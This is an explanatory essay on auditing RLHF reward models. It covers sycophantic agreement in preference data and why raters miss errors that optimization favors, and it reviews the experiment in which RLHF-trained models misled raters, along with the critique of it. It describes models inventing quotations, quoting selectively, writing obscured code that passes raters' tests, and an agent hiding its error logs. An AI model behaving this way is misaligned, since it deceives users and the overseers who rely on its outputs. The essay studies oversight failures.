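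The preference for inappropriate agreement looks small partly because, in most pairs, both replies agree inappropriately or neither does. When only one does, it wins 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In a reward model, win rates of 55% and 58% correspond to a bonus of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the same as in the earlier example of a stock opening. The calculation doesn't control for other differences between the replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data. But a weak preference in the data doesn't rule out a strong effect after optimization.

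The preference also varies a lot with the topic. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference in agreeableness was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Voters in Chatbot Arena had usually made the claim themselves, which fits the conjecture about prompt authors. But the data sets also differ in topics, countries and instructions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers also judged in the role of the user, yet the difference on these claims was only +3.4 points.

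*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports a similarly selective pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference data sets. Preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is arguably the more harmful behavior.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Even when people reward agreement, a model may have learned to agree from another part of its training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, and before any preference training, the models scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons,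 by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) seems to contradict this. By its measure, the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model more than doubled during preference training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an OLMo 3 model of the same size scored only 2 to 4 points higher after this stage.

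Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's objection lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.5. A model that started at 2, or 88% confidence, still favors the correct answer, while a model that started at 1, or 73%, now favors the wrong one. The objection moved both equally, but only the second model looks sycophantic. According to the study, later training stages mostly change how firmly a model holds its answers.

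These studies of training stages also provide less evidence about human raters than their titles suggest. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and no separate reward model. For OLMo 3, an AI judge chose the better reply in some of the pairs. Others came from "delta learning", which pairs a stronger model's reply with a weaker model's and always treats the stronger model's as better. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the full data, while training on the AI-judged pairs alone produced less than half the effect of the full data. OLMo 3 therefore became more sycophantic without a human rater choosing the agreeable reply.

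Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how instructions to an AI judge can have the same effect. They asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such sets of criteria, and with 20 others that favored the opposite of each value. Training with the first 20 led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. They had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

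Audit prompts should also include whatever the product tells the model about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph user profile placed directly before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so an audit without the profile would have badly underestimated how often GPT-4o Mini agrees with users who are wrong.

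## Why raters can miss the errors that optimization selects

A relabeling audit measures the gap between reward scores and human ratings, but not the gap between human ratings and true quality. If the reward model gives a summary a 4 and raters give it a 3, the audit shows a shortfall of 1 but not whether the summary deserved the 3. This limitation matters more because a reward model trained on raters' choices is likely to share their common mistakes.

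### Splitting the rater's value

The earlier model of an audit split the reward score s into the rater's value v and the reward model's own error e. The rater's value has two parts as well:

$$s = q + b + e, \qquad v = q + b$$

Here q is the output's true quality and b is the shared error, the amount by which raters on average overrate the output and the reward model overrates it with them. Let the three parts be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with a variance of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.5 for the reward model's own error. The rater's value then has a variance of 1.5, as before. Among outputs with the same score, each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

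$$E[q\mid s] = 0.5\,s, \qquad E[b\mid s] = 0.25\,s, \qquad E[e\mid s] = 0.25\,s$$

An output that scores 4 therefore gets a rating of 3 on average and is worth 2. It falls short of its score by 2 points, and the audit finds only one of them. In general, the hidden share of the shortfall is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(b)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

For best-of-n sampling, the average winner looks like this:

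| n | Reward score | Rater's value | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 |
| 2048 | 4.87 | 3.65 | 2.43 |

If developers collect more comparisons from the same raters, the reward model's own error shrinks, but the error it shares with the raters stays. If the model's own error disappeared completely, ratings would match scores exactly and the audit would find no shortfall, even though an output that scores 3 would still be worth only 2.

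More ratings don't help either. The scores and ratings in an audit depend on the total variance of the rater's value. That variance is 1.5 whether it comes entirely from true quality or mostly from shared error, so both cases produce the same data. Averaging over several raters removes the mistakes they make independently, but it doesn't remove b, the shared error that remains even after averaging over all raters.

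### Rare mistakes that raters like

With normal distributions, true quality at least keeps rising with the score. A rare but large shared error is worse. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains a charming invention, like the kiss at the festival, which adds 5 points to the rater's value and to the reward score but nothing to true quality. Other summaries have no shared error, and the variances of quality and of the reward model's own error are the same as before. Outputs with a given score then have these averages:

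| Reward score | Share with the invention | Rater's value | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 44% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 6.0 | 99% | 5.7 | 0.7 |

As the score rises from 3 to 6, ratings almost triple and the gap between score and rating shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3, but true quality falls by about two-thirds. An auditor would conclude from the shrinking gap that the reward model is most accurate for the highest-scoring outputs, where its scores are most misleading.

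*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result behind the earlier heavy-tail example. If the score is true value plus an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in true value eventually disappears as selection gets stronger. Suppose the shared error has such a tail, while true quality and the reward model's own error are normally distributed. Under strong enough selection, both then return to their ordinary averages, which is zero for the reward model's own error. Ratings therefore catch up with the scores, even though the selected outputs are no better than average.

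The distribution of scores gives some indirect evidence on this, because the shared error is part of the score and a heavy tail in it would show up there. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, to score 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests that large errors of either kind were rare. However, they warn that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value.

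In the example above, the same number of summaries would include about eight with scores over 5, whereas a normal distribution predicts fewer than one. This excess would alert a careful auditor, but if the auditor asked raters whether these summaries were really that good, the raters would say yes.

### Counting errors with imperfect raters

Many audits ask whether an output is right or wrong, and report the share that raters reject. Let e now stand for the true error rate, m for the miss rate and a for the false alarm rate. Raters reject the wrong outputs that they don't miss, plus some correct ones:

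$$\text{observed error rate} = e(1-m) + (1-e)\,a$$

Suppose half of a model's summaries contain a false statement. Raters miss 40% of these and wrongly reject 10% of the accurate summaries, so the observed error rate is 35%. After training, half of the summaries still contain a false statement, but the false statements are more plausible and raters miss 65% of them. If raters still wrongly reject 10% of the accurate summaries, the observed error rate falls by more than a third, to 22.5%, even though the summaries are no more accurate.

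Epidemiologists have long had a correction for imperfect screening tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the formula for the true rate:

$$e = \frac{\text{observed error rate} - a}{1-m-a}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that judge outputs, with human judgments as the truth. The same algebra works when human raters are the imperfect judges. With the new miss rate of 65%, the correction gives the true error rate of 50%. With the old miss rate of 40%, it gives 25%, half the true rate. Raters would also have rejected 22.5% of the summaries if training had cut the error rate to 25% and left the miss rate at 40%, so the observed rejection rate can't show whether training reduced errors or made them more persuasive.

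Lee and colleagues state that the correction assumes the judge is equally likely to approve a wrong output in the set used to measure it and in the set under test, although the share of correct outputs may differ. They consider this reasonable for a language model that uses the same prompt each time, but note that length and style can affect its judgments. RLHF often changes the length and style of outputs, so it is risky to measure the miss rate before training and reuse it afterwards, even with the same raters and instructions.

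Selection alone can break the assumption, without any change to the language model. Take the original summarizer, whose raters approve 65% of its outputs, and suppose a reward model predicts their approval perfectly. With best-of-4 sampling, the reward model can nearly always find a summary that raters approve:

| | Single output | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 35% | 1.5% |
| True error rate | 50% | 32% |
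| Miss rate | 40% | 96% |

Quality improves here because raters are more likely to approve accurate summaries than false ones. But raters approve almost all the wrong summaries that remain. A larger n would push the observed error rate towards zero and leave the true rate at about 31%. Correcting the observed 1.5% with the old miss and false alarm rates gives −17%. An error rate can't be negative, so the auditor could at least tell that something had changed.

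The problem also occurs in real data, though the evidence comes from language-model judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Youden's J to measure how well the same judge could recognize correct answers by two models. J equals 1 − m − a, so it is 1 when judgment is perfect and 0 when the judge approves wrong answers as often as right ones. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' biology scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could therefore produce an estimate that confidently favored the less accurate model.

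When only the miss rate changes, the corrected estimate equals the true error rate times the new J divided by the old J. In the summary example, J fell from 0.5 to 0.25, so the estimate was half the true error rate.

Measuring the miss rate again after training removes this bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the correction divides by J. Suppose raters judge 250 optimized summaries, and the auditor estimates the new miss rate from 100 summaries known to be wrong and the false alarm rate from 100 known to be accurate. If the corrected error rate is 50%, its 95% interval extends about 30 points in each direction. If experts can establish the truth about 200 summaries, it is better to have them check 200 random ones and count the errors, which gives an interval of about 7 points in each direction. Lee and colleagues' comparison of these two approaches implies that, when misses and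 false alarms are equally common, corrected ratings can beat direct checking only if raters judge at least 85% of outputs correctly, however many ratings they provide.

A raw count can also be too high. This happens when the true error rate is below a/(a + m), which is 20% at the original miss rate, because false alarms then outnumber misses. If only 5% of the summaries were wrong, raters would reject 12.5%, but the count would still fall if the remaining errors became more convincing.

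When raters find no errors, what an auditor can conclude about the true error rate depends entirely on what the auditor knows about the miss rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an AI judge of agents that handle transactions, argues that a reported error rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If raters miss every error and raise no false alarms, the observed rate is zero whatever the true rate is. But if independent data show that the miss rate is at most 65%, finding no errors in 250 outputs limits the true error rate to about 3.4%, with 95% confidence.

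### Copied summaries and the training of raters

Raters can also approve outputs because they apply a different standard from the developer's. In an early example from OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels to train models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

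The researchers found these win rates worrying. When they looked at the summaries, they saw that the models were mostly copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

The summaries that raters preferred were mostly accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only supported statements. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries passed the same check. Raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. Their preference was therefore partly justified, but the researchers concluded that raters were not evaluating the kind of quality the models were meant to learn. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because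 it is quick to check. The system also used new labels for training almost immediately, so a careless rater's judgments could affect the model before anyone noticed.

Raters also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, although no reward model had selected those sentences. Training therefore moved the models towards something raters already liked. If the same raters had carried out a relabeling audit, they would have confirmed the high scores.

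Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, report that raters considered the 2019 summaries good but the researchers considered them fairly poor. They responded by supervising raters more closely. They collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts did poorly with these raters. The new training and instructions probably explain much of the change, although the limit on summary length had also become stricter.

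The main evidence that this worked is that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 percentage points), about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, standard error 4 points). This makes another broad mismatch like the one in 2019 unlikely.

The rate of agreement between raters and researchers is much less informative about rare errors. If 2% of the pairs contained an invented detail that researchers always notice and raters always miss, agreement would fall by at most 2 points, which is one standard error. If the researchers missed the detail too, agreement would not fall at all. The rate also depends on the researchers' standard, since Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that they themselves judge to be good. Close training can bring raters' idea of quality into line with the researchers', but it can't correct mistakes that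 both groups make.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even raters who share the developer's standard and apply it carefully may lack the information they need. A person who judges an AI agent's work from a log must guess what the log leaves out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the rater compares the expected values of what might have happened, given what they can see.

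With unlimited comparisons, a reward model learns these apparent values exactly, and RLHF carried to its optimum produces the behavior that looks best to raters. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the behavior that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the model's behavior by more, on average, and it looks better to them than the truly best behavior does.
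- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the model's behavior by less, on average, but it is actually worse. The model gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behavior that looks best differs from the behavior that is best, provided that the same events always look the same to raters. Their definition of deception does not require intent to deceive. The proof covers fully optimized behavior, so it doesn't show how large the effect will be in a training run that stops earlier.

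In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The second installation succeeds half the time. If it fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages. The user values a full success at 11 points, a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5, and stopping after installing the drivers at 1.

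Raters see only the log. If it mentions the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. Raters who consider these equally likely value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The agent's options then compare as follows:

| The agent's behavior | True value | Value to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
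| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

In a simulation with these numbers, the agent learned to hide its errors. A relabeling audit would not reveal the problem, because raters would see the same kind of log and again rate the agent's behavior at 4.5 on average, as the reward model predicted, although it is worth only 3.0.

The raters mistakenly treat half of the silent logs as cases where the agent stopped. That may have been reasonable before training, but the trained agent never stops after the drivers, so every silent log now hides a failure. Raters who knew this would value a silent log at −5 and would judge hiding errors accurately. Lang and colleagues show that the gap always disappears when raters know precisely how the model behaves and reason perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. Raters need less than that in this example, where the incentive to hide errors disappears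 once they suspect a hidden failure in more than five-sixths of the silent logs.

But too much suspicion causes overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to show raters what it did. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because attempting the installation is worth −2.5 on average. Stopping leaves a silent log, however, and raters who suspect a hidden failure in 90% of silent logs value it at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation with full logging, and the log usually shows a failure. The copied summaries of 2019 look similar in one respect, because a copied sentence is easy to verify and hurried raters may underrate an equally accurate summary in the model's own words.

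A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best behavior in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example from the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so raters' choices can't show how much they value each kind of success separately. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), shows that this ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs about everything they might see cover, in a linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur, just as enough independent equations let you solve for every unknown. Finding out what raters believe is difficult in practice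 because it requires already knowing a good deal about their mistakes.

### When the undercount would be small

Raters miss little of the shortfall when they can easily see the errors that optimization favors, as with the profane gymnastics summaries. They are likely to miss more when a confident tone hides the errors, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study often overlooked such errors. If RLHF makes outputs more assertive, the miss rate should rise.

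Light optimization also helps. In the three-part model, the hidden gap is 0.36 points at n = 4 and 1.22 points at n = 2048, assuming normal distributions and independence between quality and error. The best-of-4 table shows how quickly the miss rate can rise when a reward model predicts raters' approval very well.

The raters in the audit may also differ from those whose judgments trained the reward model. Suppose the new raters make only half of the old raters' shared error, measured by its variance, and add no errors of their own. If an output scores 4, they would rate it 2.5 instead of 3. Since the output is worth 2, the audit would find three-quarters of the shortfall instead of half. Hiring new people won't achieve this if they have the same information, the same few minutes and the same misconceptions.

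Raters can't miss more errors than there are, so the undercount is small in absolute terms when errors are rare. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 65% lowers the observed error rate by one percentage point. A difference of that size may be acceptable for summaries of Reddit posts but not for medical advice.

An auditor can't confirm from ratings alone that the miss rate has stayed low. To measure the rate, the auditor needs optimized outputs whose correctness someone has established independently of the raters. To see whether the rate has changed, the auditor also needs a similar set from before optimization.

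## The experiment on RLHF and misled raters, and the challenge to it

In an experiment published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues measured how often raters missed errors before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. After training, raters approved of the outputs more and missed many more errors, while accuracy stayed about the same. Critics have since found that the models were trained on severely shortened texts, so it is unclear how much of this effect would occur under ordinary training.

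### Two tasks with known answers

The first task uses QUALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it. The second task uses APPS, a collection of programming problems, and the model writes a Python program for each one.

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. One was a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 531 answers with arguments, and the other was a version of DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. The researchers then trained both further with PPO.

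They tried two reward models for the answers. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples in which people had judged an answer and its argument without a time limit. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated raters with a rule. In a pilot study, raters had often checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the ratings. The rule also had the raters' main weakness, because it could reward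 a wrong program that passed both simple tests.

Thirty-five native English speakers from the freelance platform Upwork judged the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but after a trial they dropped those who did badly, simply agreed with the model, cheated or worked carelessly, so the remaining raters were probably better than average. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests of their own. They didn't know which model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

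Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

This gave raters a good reason to find the right answer but also to overstate their confidence. A rater who is 60% sure earns $5.80 on average by claiming to be certain and $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" judgments, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

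### Approval, accuracy and misses

A judgment counted as approval if the rater's confidence that the output was correct was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The results for each reward were:

| | Answers, task-specific reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
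| Raters' overall error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' overall error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little change | −1.8 points | little change |

The raters' overall error rate includes false alarms as well as misses. Judging the answers was hard even before RLHF, when raters were wrong more than 40% of the time. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

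Wen and colleagues computed the miss rates only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. Otherwise, the miss rate could have risen just because the trained model made its mistakes on questions that are harder to judge. The comparison is closest for questions with two options, because both models must have chosen the same wrong answer and raters saw an argument for it from each. It is less exact for programs, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways. The restriction also explains why the first two columns start from different miss rates, although the starting model was the same.

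Each comparison used 250 questions. The two models were both right on 100 of them and both wrong on another 100, so each miss rate comes from about 100 questions. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the judgments are independent, so increases of 18 to 24 points are very unlikely to be chance.

The evidence that approval rose is weaker. On each of the remaining 50 questions, only one of the models was right, and the researchers weighted all the judgments to reflect how common each case was. Even without the extra uncertainty from weighting, a change in approval has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 6-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the 9.4-point gain is only about two standard errors.

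The published figures also show which outputs gained approval. Let A be the share of outputs that raters approve, E the share they misjudge and c the share that are correct. Approved outputs are either correct or wrong, and misjudged outputs are either wrong and approved or correct and rejected. The change in the share of outputs that are both correct and approved is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta A - \Delta E + \Delta c}{2}$$

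For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues report that approval rose by 9.4 points, the raters' error rate rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The share of outputs that were both correct and approved therefore rose by only 0.1 points, and the other 9.3 points of added approval went to wrong answers. If the correctness of the programs did not change, their entire gain in approval also came from wrong programs. If correctness also stayed the same with the task-specific reward model, training with it led raters to approve about 11 more wrong answers per hundred outputs and about 5 fewer correct ones. An audit that recorded only approval would have shown all three results as improvements.

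### Checks on the raters

A few easily misled raters could have caused the increase in errors, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on outputs from before and after training. The rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, for 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten people who judged programs. Tests on these differences gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, mainly because so few people judged programs.

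Raters worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes for answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase in misses and that the PPO code worked. For answers, though, the comparison is not quite fair. The reward for correctness did not depend on the arguments, which remained unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Some of the difference may therefore come from poor arguments rather than greater honesty.

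### How wrong outputs persuaded raters

Both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model argued for the wrong option with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The starting model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant to its answer or supported the other option.

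Some of the evidence was real but selective. In one story, the Belphins, who govern Earth, are robots. Both models answered that they are an alien race and quoted parts of the story in support. A rater rejected the starting model's argument because the quotation did not rule out that the Belphins were robots, but the trained model's quotations convinced the rater. Checking that a quotation appears in the story does not expose this kind of error.

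The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, which raters noticed immediately. The trained model usually kept to its choice, and any faults in its reasoning were harder to find. Training had removed many of the contradictions that helped raters recognize wrong answers. A reward model could still reasonably favor consistency, which is normally a virtue in an argument.

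The programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the starting model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the problem's APPS tests, and the trained model's wrong program passed 26.8%. The trained model's program still passed every test the rater wrote. The starting model's program was clearly organized, so its error was easy to locate. The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones, which were similar to the tests used for the reward.

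Raters also tended to look for code that fails in unusual cases, such as a program that tries to read an item before the start of a list. The trained model wrote less code of this kind. For a problem about whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a line, the starting model's program contained such an error, and the rater found it easily. The trained model's program was also wrong but passed all five of the rater's tests.

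Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves may be misled in the same way. The worry is reasonable for programs, because a developer who spends ten minutes on one would probably also start with a few simple tests.

### A detector that did not transfer

If raters miss these errors, a detector that reads the model's internal activity might still find them. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. Researchers at Anthropic had used one to detect a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. They recorded the model's activity on two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is helpful and one in which it denies this. Subtracting one recording from the other gives a direction, and a new output's score is the position of its activity along that direction.

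This method detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance. Even when the researchers replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result, the probe still did little better than chance on the programs from their own RLHF model.

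The failure shows that success against a deliberately built sleeper agent does not carry over to errors from RLHF, but it leaves open whether another probe could find them. A sleeper agent writes flawed code in response to a trigger, and its internal activity may differ clearly when the trigger is present. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to detect.

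### The text missing from training

The experiment's importance depends largely on how ordinary the training was. Sharma and colleagues had told a model to deceive people, and other researchers had used rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues presented their finding as an unintended result of standard practice.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared online on December 1, 2025, and in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They had wanted to extend the experiment, so they reran its code for answers with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward score rose and accuracy fell slightly.

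Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always gives the same letter is right half the time, regardless of the passage. This fits the original accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after.

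One possible reason is that the code cut each passage after 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and in about 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened version did not contain enough information to answer the question. By that estimate, a model that always found the answer when it was there and guessed otherwise would get only 56% or 57% of questions right. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly with the full passage, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

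The inputs to both reward models were the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but none of the passage. This is like scoring summaries of the beach post without the post. A reward model can't detect that the kiss is invented, so it can only reward how plausible and well written the summary is. The language model usually couldn't find the correct answer either, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

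Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper does not mention these choices. They are right that it does not mention that the code shortened the passages. Their claim is slightly too strong about the reward models, because a table in the paper's appendix lists those models' inputs and the passage is not among them. But few readers would have concluded from the table that the reward models never saw the passage, since it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, where the code includes the shortened version.

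The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues say this affected about 35% of problems in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed analysis, and they don't explain the difference. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could partly explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not train a corrected programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that task.

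### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the question-answering set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts about 128,000. They also prompted the model to reason before choosing an option, whereas the original prompt required the answer first.

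With the full text, RLHF clearly taught this model to answer more questions correctly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward score rose. The training curve in their appendix goes from 36% to 70%. They don't explain the different starting points, but early in training the model often failed to finish its answers, which may be part of the reason.

The run changed several things at once, so they did another in which they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. The results of all their runs were:

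| | Shortened passages | Full passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward score rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not tried |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance, with no decline | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the missing text greatly affects accuracy. But reintroducing the cuts did not bring back what the critics call reward hacking, a rising reward score together with falling accuracy. In their summary, the critics attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, but their results don't support this, because the change of model or prompts was enough to remove it. They acknowledge that they did not test these two changes separately, but argue that either explanation would mean the original result is fragile.

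The new prompts may have had a large effect. They told the language model to support its argument with quotations and said that a fact checker would mark each one as verified if it matched the passage exactly. They also told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Such a check targets invented evidence, one of the main ways the original model persuaded raters. If the check was also active in the run with shortened passages, it could explain why reward hacking did not return.

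The critics' definition of reward hacking is also too narrow for this question. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that raters approved more outputs although accuracy hardly changed. Raters would also approve more outputs if a model's arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance, but this would not be reward hacking by the critics' definition. Only human ratings could show whether this happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not collect any.

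They had the resources for only one training run at a time, and each took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They describe their evidence from the new runs as partial and don't claim to have tested the whole paper. They think the flaws in the code are serious enough to cast doubt on the conclusions even without these runs.

### The reply of the original researchers

In a written reply, the original researchers stand by their claim. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying how a problem arises, and say that flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to know whether a flawed reward leads a model to deceive human raters. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behavior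 intentional, since automatic measures such as ROUGE and reward models trained on human preferences can be exploited too. They also argue that their reward models differed enough from real raters that deceiving those raters counts as unintended. But they add that "intentionality is a spectrum" and accept that people may draw the line elsewhere.

They also defend the set-up as realistic. Popular software for reinforcement learning often shortens texts, and the leading companies have the resources to train on long ones, but many others may not. The researchers withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier research on debate between AI models had also used judges who could not read the whole passage.

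The point about intention is fair. Most reward models have flaws, so if using any exploitable reward counted as trying to produce deception, almost no RLHF experiment could study unintended deception.

The defense of leaving out the passage is less convincing. In three minutes, a rater reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of an average passage, or search it for a particular quotation. The reward model could do neither without the passage. The judges in the debate research also had help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations. And the argument about rushed readers applies only to the task-specific reward model, though the general one didn't have the passage either.

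The original paper also presents its training as a "standard RLHF pipeline", which is hard to reconcile with the description as a model organism. A developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally make sure that the model can read the document. Shortened texts may well be common, but a developer would usually consider it a mistake to lose the necessary information in more than four out of five cases.

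### What remains of the result

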